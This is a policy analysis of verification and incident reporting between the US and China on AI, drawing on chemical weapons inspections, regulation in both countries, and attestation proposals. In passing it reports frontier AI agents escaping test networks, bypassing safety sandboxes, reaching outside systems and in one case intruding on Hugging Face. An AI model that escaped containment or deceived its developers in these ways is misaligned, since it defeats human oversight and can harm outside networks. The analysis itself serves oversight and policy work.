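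An American draft might say that "loss of control" happens when an AI system acts on a computer its operator did not authorise it to use. One Chinese expert might ask whether it still counts if the operator notices within a minute and shuts the system down. Another might ask about a system that stays within its permissions but deletes the record of what it did. From this exchange, each government would learn which failures the other takes seriously, but not whether they have happened in a Chinese or American laboratory, although an oddly precise question might make people wonder.

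Once the definition was finished, an officer on the incident channel could use "loss of control" in a notice and know that the reader in Beijing understood it the same way. But the drafters can define only the terms they agree on, and under time pressure they would be tempted to leave out the contested ones. An AI glossary without an entry for "incident" would be easy to finish but of little help to that officer.

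## Inspections China accepts: the Chemical Weapons Convention

On chemical weapons, China has gone beyond supporting universal rules and let foreign inspectors into its factories to check that it complies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 member states run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors have visited Chinese sites for almost three decades. These visits are evidence that China will sometimes open its capabilities to outsiders.

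### Checking the count

By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office.

The OPCW's statements support the industrial figure. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, told member states on 25 November 2024 that the 500th industry inspection in China had taken place earlier that month, and that China had hosted more than 10 per cent of all such inspections worldwide (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024)). The last eight inspections are a little odd, because only 25 industry inspections remained on the OPCW's worldwide schedule after October, and China would have had to receive about a third of them. The two sides may count slightly differently, but the gap is too small to matter.

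The other 193 inspections were outside civilian industry. Most concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War. The OPCW had carried out 168 of these by September 2024 (OPCW, 2024). China has good reason to welcome them, because the Convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying the weapons and the inspectors document how much remains. The 508 industrial inspections are therefore better evidence of China's openness.

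### How a routine inspection works

Each member state declares every year which of its plants make, use or trade certain chemicals. The Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals in three schedules, and a fourth class covers other plants that make organic chemicals. The site and inspection counts below come from the OPCW (2025) report on 2024.

| Class | Example | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
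|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: possible weapons ingredients with some lawful uses | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3: possible weapons ingredients that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Many ordinary products | 4,441 | 137 |

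Plants in riskier classes are more likely to be inspected. The OPCW picks plants in the Schedule 3 and "other" classes at random, with lower odds for a site that it has already inspected under another class. The Convention also caps inspections of these two classes at 20 a year in any one country, and China received 20 in 2016. Chinese officials said around that time that their country had about a quarter of the world's inspectable sites. If that is still so, a Chinese plant in these classes can expect an inspection about once every sixty years, and China's record number of inspections partly reflects how many plants it has.

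Inspectors compare what they find with the country's declaration. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, only six included sampling. Inspectors found issues that needed further attention in 11, and after 108 they recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Trade reports have similar problems. When one member ships a listed chemical to another, both report it to the OPCW, which can then compare the two reports. The reports did not match for 567 of 807 larger shipments in 2023. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical errors, but nobody would have noticed them if only the exporter had reported.

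### Managed access

Managed access is a set of methods that let inspectors check whether a plant is making weapons while its owner protects its recipes from competitors. The Convention sets them out most fully for inspections that one country requests of another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. A host that withholds something must make a reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way.

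Suppose a pesticide company in Jiangsu has found a cheaper way to run a reaction. It can cover the panel showing temperature and pressure, and the inspectors can still test a sample, which shows them only whether nerve agent ingredients are present.

The OPCW also protects confidential information. Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. One asked not to be named, and the OPCW still calls it only "a State Party", even though outside analysts widely identify it as South Korea.

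### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection.

No country had ever requested a challenge inspection as of October 2025, according to the OPCW's background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Governments have had reason to request one. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons and misled inspectors about its programme. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

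The procedure has drawbacks for the accuser. A host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, which gives it time to clean up. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused looks innocent and may demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it can't deter much, because nobody has carried it out since the convention took effect in 1997.

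Routine inspections do not fill the gap, because they check what a country has declared. In May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Syria's former government had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. China's 508 inspections provide good evidence about the plants it has declared, but almost none about any it may not have declared.

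### Why China could accept this

The Convention's rules are the same for every member, and the inspectors work for an international body. The ban was less burdensome for China than for its rivals. The United States and Russia had to destroy large arsenals under foreign supervision, while China is not among the eight countries that declared stockpiles. China ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before it took effect.

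The convention bans chemical weapons entirely, so no member may keep a lead in them, and a member that complies has no military advantage to hide from inspectors. China takes a similar position on other weapons. It says it would accept international verification of a multilateral, nondiscriminatory treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. That offer commits China to little while the negotiations are stalled, but China makes no such offer for its existing warheads, where it is behind.

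Trade gave China another reason to join. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention. In 2023, 59 members took part in transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals. Staying out would have hurt China's growing chemical industry, which is now the largest in the world.

China also had to prepare at home to join the Convention. It issued its main regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before ratifying, and now has provincial offices for the Convention and an office in its industry ministry for daily coordination, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

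### What China objects to

During the negotiations in Geneva, Chinese diplomats resisted letting one country demand an inspection of another anywhere and at any time, because they feared a rival would use such inspections to spy. The United States had proposed them in 1984, but by 1991 it had backed away from the idea, partly to protect its own secret sites.

In the summer of 1993, months after China signed the Convention, American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors opened its containers in Saudi Arabia with American experts present and found none of the chemicals, but Washington refused to apologise. The incident strengthened China's suspicions. When China ratified the Convention, it attached a declaration that members should not abuse challenge inspections or use them to harm security interests unrelated to chemical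 weapons.

The United States also has reservations about inspections, and a 1998 law lets its president refuse any that he considers a threat to national security, although the Convention gives members no such right.

China's later complaints are mostly about how members run the OPCW. *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (State Council Information Office, 2005) praised the Convention's strict verification but called on the OPCW to distribute inspections fairly. In November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in a statement that the organisation was becoming politicised and that members were calling votes instead of seeking consensus. This matters to Beijing because votes can give inspectors new powers, as in 2018, when a majority overrode objections from Russia and others and let the OPCW name the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Before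 joining any AI inspectorate, China would want to know whether a majority could later widen its mandate.

### The same conditions in AI

No treaty bans any class of AI model, so inspectors would have no list of banned models to check against. The Convention already prohibits developing a chemical weapon with any tool, including AI, but detecting this would mean reading users' conversations instead of sampling tanks. The OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI in January 2025 and has co-hosted a workshop with China on AI and chemical safety. Both deal with chemistry, and an AI model that attacks power grids would be outside the OPCW's remit.

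The lead is a bigger obstacle. A pesticide company can hide its recipe because inspectors are checking for something else. If they are checking how capable an AI model is, that capability is the secret, and hiding it leaves nothing to inspect. There is a precedent in biology, where American companies had valuable secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

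AI disarmament is hard to confirm because models can be copied. The OPCW could watch the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model cannot know whether someone kept a copy elsewhere. Limits on the size of what a country may build raise other technical problems. A rule about how a company handles its models is easier to check because the inspector doesn't need to account for every copy.

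AI also has no inspectorate, and no international network for testing models comparable to the OPCW's laboratories. The OPCW had four years to prepare between the signing of the Convention and its entry into force, and it now relies on a network of laboratories that must keep passing its tests. At the end of 2024 the network had 33 laboratories in 25 countries, including two in China and three in the United States, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. When Ukraine reported a gas grenade in September 2024, two of these laboratories analysed the samples separately and both found tear gas.

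Finally, an AI agreement would need to offer China an incentive to join comparable to the trade in chemicals. The obvious one is access to chips, but Washington is not offering that in exchange for inspections.

### A civilian pilot

The convention's laboratory network could be copied for AI fairly soon. A neutral office could send an open-weight model to testers in several countries and accredit those who find the weaknesses the office already knows about, instead of the two governments testing the same model and comparing scores.

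Uniform declarations are also possible now if they leave out computing power. Each government could list the civilian laboratories where companies test AI for dangerous skills and state which rules apply there. Companies already publicise much of this work, so the list would disclose little new information.

The neutral office needs secure funding. In November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues in full. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said it would pause operational activities in December (The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). In a body with two main members, either could stop the inspections by not paying. Payment a few years in advance would reduce that risk.

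Managed access works for yes-or-no questions whose answers don't depend on how good the model is, including several about safe handling.

| Question | What inspectors would see | What the company could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test network sealed? | Cables, settings and a live attempt to reach an outside address | The model and its tasks |
| Does the company guard its unpublished weights? | Access records with numbers in place of names | The file and its size |
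| Did the required safety tests take place? | Dated records | Questions and scores |
| Can staff stop a runaway agent? | A drill with a harmless program | The company's own agents |

In a first version, inspectors from third countries could visit two laboratories in each country a year, which the office would pick at random from the lists. They would report to both governments only whether each point was in order or needed follow-up. The inspections would exclude data centres used for training, as well as military and intelligence laboratories, and neither government could demand a visit to a site of its choice. Leaving out such demands would remove the part of the chemical regime that China most distrusts, and little would be lost if nobody would have used it.

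The pilot would share the main weakness of routine chemical inspections. A company could run its riskiest tests at a laboratory its government left off the list, and a network sealed on the day of the visit might be open a week later. The pilot would still catch carelessness, which is how the OpenAI agents got out.

Inspectors from neutral countries would not fully reassure American companies, and no American law requires AI companies to admit foreign inspectors. The pilot would have to start with companies that volunteer, or wait for Congress to require inspections.

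## Reporting to one's own regulator, and telling a foreign government

Chinese officials already know a good deal about Chinese AI products, because companies have to report to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before they offer most chatbots to the public. Beijing's reluctance to disclose capabilities is therefore mostly about who receives the information. Foreign inspectors may never enter a Chinese AI laboratory, but this suggests an alternative in which each government does its own checking and tells the other only that it has done so.

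### What Chinese companies file

China built up these duties one problem at a time. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) lists regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI services (2023). Breaking any of them can lead to fines or other penalties. A company launching a chatbot for the Chinese public now faces three main requirements.

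- Algorithm registration. Within ten working days of launching a service that could influence public opinion, the company files its name, the type of algorithm, the purpose of the service and its own assessment of the algorithm's safety.
- Security assessment. The 2023 measures require one for generative services of the same kind. In practice the company sends its test results and other documents to the CAC's provincial office and waits for approval.
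- Testing. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. The standard isn't binding on paper, but regulators use it when they review applications.

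*China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a draft rule that would also require companion chatbot providers to submit a security assessment once they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), such assessments are now mandatory, and app stores must check that a service complies before listing it.

The CAC publishes lists of the algorithms and generative services it has registered, with the company's name and, for algorithms, a short description. It does not publish the assessments, test questions or scores, so a foreign analyst can see that a chatbot was registered but not how it performed in testing.

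The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. If an unreleased model escaped from a test network, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, its developer might therefore have filed nothing about it.

Newer requirements come closer to addressing that danger. The CAC has recently demanded behaviour controls, traceability of models, security testing, and protection against system vulnerabilities and loss of control, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of an October 2026 Project Syndicate commentary by Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin. In May, the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according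 to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

It is unclear how much of this a regulator can enforce. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the May document "high-level opinions", which in Chinese practice usually means detailed rules come later. A mandatory national standard on agent safety is still being drafted.

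### Why a company cannot simply tell Washington

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wanted to send its test results to CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. CAISI is a technical body, but the Commerce Department also enforces US export controls on chips, so the company's lawyers would probably tell it to seek approval first.

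If a government laboratory ran some of the tests, the results might also be secret. The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. It also obliges officials to protect "work secrets", a lower category of information that could do some harm if leaked. A 2021 regulation bars anyone in China from passing an unpublished software flaw to a foreign organisation other than the maker of the product.

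Article 32 of the Export Control Law of 2020 bars people in China from sending information related to export controls abroad if it could endanger national security. In October 2026 the government also proposed controls on AI technology itself. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

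- at least 10^26 computing operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations

Core technology includes weights, source code and architecture. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December and said that it exempts AI technology already in the public domain.

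One part has applied since 16 October. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry, stating the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade. Registration covers sales of the technology, licences for its use abroad, transfers to foreign control, and anything else the ministry later specifies. Telling a foreign government that a test took place does not fall under any of the first three. Handing over the test itself might be more difficult, at least for hacking tests. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would restrict AI tools that find software vulnerabilities and prohibit some that write malicious code, and a realistic hacking test may contain both.

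These laws restrain companies and individual officials much more than they restrain the state. Article 36 lets the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Beijing could therefore approve a statement to Washington without changing any law.

American officials face barriers too. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Export controls can also cover models. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce office reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models, and in July that the department had withdrawn an export control order on Anthropic's core models. An American official would need a lawyer before describing an unreleased model to a Chinese counterpart, much as the Hangzhou company would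 in the other direction.

### What American companies must report

Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would have changed this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress.

Some US states have passed their own reporting laws. Since January 2026, California has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

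California defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and began in a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it. California's office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to.

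In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise to find and fix safety problems, but according to Lee and Hedlin, the accord does not require them to notify a regulator or meet a deadline. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. The force is not a regulator, so another body would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable rules.

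Federal testing is also small for the size of the industry. CAISI has about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Lee and Hedlin cite.

Both governments would therefore struggle to fill in an incident notice. Lee and Hedlin argue that companies do not currently give either government the information that the channel agreed in September would need, and that this matters more than whether the governments are willing to use the channel. They describe the Chinese problem quite differently from the American one. Beijing has wide legal authority over its companies, but the CAC shares responsibility for AI with the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. Many of the people with the most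 technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

They also say that China has no equivalent of CAISSI, meaning no specialised central body with a mandate for AI safety. This needs qualifying, because Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) had already described a Chinese AI safety institute in a study for the Carnegie Endowment. However, that institute is a network of existing research bodies and is not a regulator. Officials from the CAC and the planning commission have instead visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models.

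### A statement that the check took place

An attestation is one government's formal statement to another that a domestic check was done, without disclosing the results. Governments rely on such statements in other fields. American and European drug regulators accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, under an agreement fully in effect for human medicines since July 2019. But they spent years beforehand assessing each other's inspectorates, and they exchange inspection reports when asked, so they have much better reasons for confidence than Washington and Beijing would.

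The closest published proposal for AI is looser. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, sets out the parallel approach that MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed for their exchange of test methods, and thinks binding reciprocal commitments are unlikely for now. Attestation would add a fixed list of questions that both governments answer about particular models. Without a list, officials could talk for years about how seriously they take safety without discussing any specific model.

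Beijing will care who writes the list of questions. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on evaluation methods and incident reporting but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Each government could write half of the questions, and both would answer all of them.

The two governments also need a rule for which models count. California and China's draft export list both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. But ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that no released Chinese model had reached it, and that the largest had used about a fifth as much. With that threshold, only American officials would be sending forms. A threshold of two trillion parameters would cover four Chinese models, but American companies seldom publish their parameter counts.

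The top-ten test in China's draft is a better starting point. Anyone can look up a public ranking, so sending a form would reveal nothing about who had trained what. But the two governments would have to choose one ranking, since the published ones disagree, and a company that releases nothing would never appear on it.

### One release, followed through

Suppose the Hangzhou company finishes a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in March. It runs its own tests and files the results with the provincial cyberspace office. A state-backed laboratory repeats the hacking tests in April, and officials read its results. On 4 May the company publishes the weights, and two weeks later the model enters the top ten of the agreed ranking. The CAC then has 14 days to send Washington a completed form.

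The table shows the Chinese answers beside those American officials might send about a new closed model from a San Francisco company. All the answers are invented, but those on legal duties follow current rules.

| Question | Chinese answer | American answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do binding rules require tests before release? | Yes, mainly on content and security | No federal rule; California makes large developers publish their approach | Published law |
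| Which dangers did testers cover? | Hacking and loss of control; not biological weapons | All three | What the testers look for |
| Who ran the tests? | The company; a state laboratory repeated one set | The company; CAISSI ran some by voluntary agreement | How closely the state is involved |
| Did an official read the results before release? | Yes | Some of them | The same |
| Did testers use the version that the company released? | Yes | No, an earlier one | Very little |
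| Did the results lead the developer to add safeguards? | Left blank | Left blank | That the model has a dangerous skill |

The last question should come off the list because the answer could come close to disclosing a test result. If the American company added safeguards after its biology tests, its model was good enough at biology to need them.

Washington learns most from the second row. According to the Chinese form, nobody tested the model for help with biological weapons. This is information about policy and does not show a rival how good the model is. But American officials can see from it where to offer a test method, and that they should examine this model themselves, which they can do because the weights are public. Beijing learns that American officials saw only some of the results and that the testers had an earlier version of the model. Chinese officials could reasonably ask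 what changed afterwards.

The American form contains less government knowledge than the Chinese one, even though the San Francisco company has probably published far more about its model than the Hangzhou company. An American official would be signing for tests the government had mostly not seen. The form should therefore let the sender distinguish between "we ran this test", "we read the results" and "the company told us". Otherwise, a cautious official would be safest not answering.

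Neither side learns whether the model did well on its tests. The Hangzhou model could have failed its hacking tests badly and gone on sale anyway, and every answer on the Chinese form would still be true. Each government also has to trust that the tests were competent. Asking a model ten questions in one afternoon could count as testing for loss of control unless the list sets a minimum.

### How a false answer could come out

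A government is less likely to lie if an honest "no" does it little harm. The two sides could agree to keep the forms confidential and not penalize a "no". Beijing would then have little reason to claim biology tests that had not happened.

If a Chinese form did contain a lie, outsiders might notice if the model was open-weight. Researchers said in September that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard. If a Chinese form had said that testers checked this model for loss of control, American officials could have asked about the finding. It wouldn't prove that the form was false, because a test can miss things. Several such findings about models from the same country would suggest that its tests were poor or had never been run.

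Chinese officials have less to work with when American models are closed. They can use the product where the company allows it and read what the company publishes. They could also compare dates, since a company may announce that it finished training a model after the date its government gave for the end of testing. Former employees of American companies can talk to journalists and courts. A Chinese engineer who publicly contradicted the CAC would take a much greater risk, so this kind of exposure would mostly catch false reports from the American side.

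An incident would be the hardest evidence to explain away. If the Hangzhou model later broke into an American network, investigators would ask what its testers had done and could compare the answer with what Beijing had claimed on the form.

Conversation can expose a weak claim earlier. Sheehan writes that Americans can't simply trust Chinese officials who say they are testing for a risk, but that discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that US–China exchanges last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in coming. A meeting every six months to discuss the forms from the previous half-year would fit that description.

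Military models would not appear on a public ranking, and none of these checks would reach them.

### Is the regulator looking for the right things?

The CAC has long been concerned mainly with what people in China read online, and its tests grew out of that work. Most of the 31 risks in TC260-003 concern forbidden or discriminatory content, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. An American who received a CAC attestation could fairly object that the regulator had checked for politically subversive content.

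Recent evidence gives this objection some support. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a new state-led benchmark would address data leaks and hallucinations, which are real problems but not the ones that worry Washington most. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's tougher enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

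But Chinese officials have begun to describe other dangers. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September that frontier models had bypassed sandboxes and gained access to outside systems during safety tests. In The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson defended the October proposal partly by citing attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state actors. Sheehan adds that regulators first built their registration and testing system to control information and have since used it for other purposes, including emerging safeguards on agents. Regulators who already collect test reports can use the same system to request different tests.

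The objection is weaker for hacking and loss of control than it was two years ago, although officials' warnings are better documented than any resulting tests. It remains strong for biology. Wang said that AI makes biology and genetics easier to enter, but described this as a threat to research ethics and did not mention weapons. A form with a separate question about each danger handles this fairly well, because a regulator that does not test for biological weapons has to say so. If the only question were whether the model had passed its national safety assessment, the answer would hide the gap.

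China could make a similar complaint. Its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard. CAISI's job is to look for threats to Americans. If an American agency found that a model was unusually good at breaking into Chinese power companies, it might regard this as useful, and the United States would still truthfully state on its form that testers had covered hacking.

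## What is lost when capabilities are not disclosed

Washington can learn from an attestation that a Chinese laboratory tested a model for hacking, but not how well the model can hack. Most measures that suit Beijing leave out this kind of information. China loses information too, and may lose more than the United States does, because its testers cannot download the best American models.

### Five costs

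Suppose the two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Nobody outside a data centre can watch a training run, so each government would have only the other's word that it was keeping to the limit. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same weakness. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and ran a large secret germ weapons programme for years afterwards. American officials grew suspicious when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect, and Moscow blamed tainted meat. This weakness also harms a government that complies, because it cannot prove that it is doing so.

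Outsiders may also fail to notice when an AI model gains a dangerous skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It saw some of the largest jumps so far in April 2026, in the American models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The results prompted international warnings, and defenders had some time to prepare. If a model in an American or Chinese military laboratory made a similar jump, no outside tester would see it, and power companies and hospitals would get no warning.

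Planners who lack facts about a rival tend to assume the worst and build for it. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this conclusion almost entirely to presumption. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. On AI, Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank). Beijing could hardly disprove his claim without letting someone look inside Chinese laboratories.

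Better information might not be enough to calm such fears. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. But one fear she describes is that China has a secret advantage that benchmarks miss, and only disclosure or good spying could show whether it does.

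A government that receives an incident notice needs to know how worried to be. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but reached step 17 on average (CAISI 2026). A single intrusion is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can usually do. If Washington reported only that an escaped agent had copied files from two servers in Guangdong, the agent could be a weak one that got lucky or a strong one that its operators stopped early. The victim could clean up its network either way, but Beijing could not judge whether to expect such accidents once a decade or once a week.

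The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the Hugging Face attack and take their questions. The stronger side would be disclosing capabilities without asking for anything in return, and the briefing would answer the question that a bare notice leaves open.

Finally, when capabilities are not disclosed, a weak agreement may pass for a strong one. Leaders like to announce agreements, and an announcement about AI safety sounds much the same whether or not anyone can check compliance. Legislators who believe that the two countries have dealt with a danger may spend less on defending against it. It is hard to know how often this happens, and inspections would not entirely prevent it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors can confirm compliance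 with a rule, such as a limit on the computing used in training, the rule may still fail to address the danger it is meant to reduce. A simple remedy would be for the agreement to state what neither government can check.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has an unreleased model able to shut down a power grid. It would therefore expect 20 out of 100 rivals that looked exactly like China to have such a model.

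Beijing pledges that it has no such model. If a government with the model would be as likely to make this pledge as one without it, the pledge carries no information, and Washington's estimate stays at 20 per cent.

American analysts then look for outside evidence, such as unusual purchases of equipment or unexplained intrusions. Suppose they find a suspicious sign 70 per cent of the time when the model exists and 20 per cent of the time when it does not. The sign would then appear in 14 of the 20 rivals with the model and 16 of the 80 without it. If China shows the sign, the chance that it has the model is 14 in 30, or about 47 per cent.

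If the two countries had a disclosure regime in which inspectors saw test results, the inspections might raise an alarm 95 per cent of the time when a rival had the model and 5 per cent of the time when it did not. Among 100 rivals, 20 of which had the model, the alarm would sound for 19 of those 20 and for 4 of the other 80. An alarm would therefore raise the estimated probability that a rival has the model from 20 per cent to 19 in 23, or about 83 per cent.

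A government with something to hide would make both methods less reliable. It could move the work to a military site and buy equipment through intermediaries. Suppose this cuts the chance of a suspicious sign from 70 to 30 per cent. Suppose also that, under the disclosure regime, keeping the model off the list of declared sites cuts the chance of an alarm from 95 to 50 per cent, and that the false alarm rates don't change.

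| What Washington relies on | Alarm if the model exists | Alarm if it does not | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Outside evidence, with concealment | 30% | 20% | 27% | 18% |
| Disclosure regime | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |
| Disclosure regime, with concealment | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

When a rival conceals its capabilities, outside evidence is nearly useless, because the estimated chance that the rival has the model stays close to 20 per cent whatever analysts find. Concealment weakens the disclosure regime's clean reports more than its alarms. It raises the chance that a rival with a clean report has the model from about 1 per cent to 12 per cent. Routine chemical inspections have the same weakness, since they can miss undeclared sites.

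The example also shows how false alarms could contribute to a race. Suppose Washington speeds up its own programme whenever it puts the probability that a rival has the model above 40 per cent. If it relies on outside evidence and rivals conceal nothing, it speeds up in response to 30 of the 100 rivals, 16 of which do not have the model. Under the disclosure regime, it speeds up in response to 23, only 4 of which do not have it. China is much more likely to be one of the 80 rivals without the model than one of the 20 with it, so its reluctance to disclose may prompt an American build-up in response to a model it does not have.

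The starting estimate also matters a great deal. Outside evidence that moves one American official's estimate from 20 to 47 per cent would move a colleague's from 50 to 78. The disclosure regime would bring them much closer together, at 83 and 95 per cent. If neither method raises an alarm, they would end up at 9 and 27 per cent with outside evidence, but at 1 and 5 per cent with disclosure. Disclosure would therefore help most where people start with very different fears, as the officials and experts Qian describes seem to.

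### What outsiders can measure without permission

The example is too pessimistic about released models, because outsiders can test those directly. Several organisations now publish estimates of the capability gap, using different methods.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. For any given day, it takes the best Chinese model to date and calculates how long before that day the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. The average uses model data only up to about the end of 2025.

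In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average difference was eight points on its index, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, but that split nearly matches the one between Chinese and American models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and warned that the gap might widen to nine.

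AISI's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested some of the models on the simulated network that Kimi K3 later attacked. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the network. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

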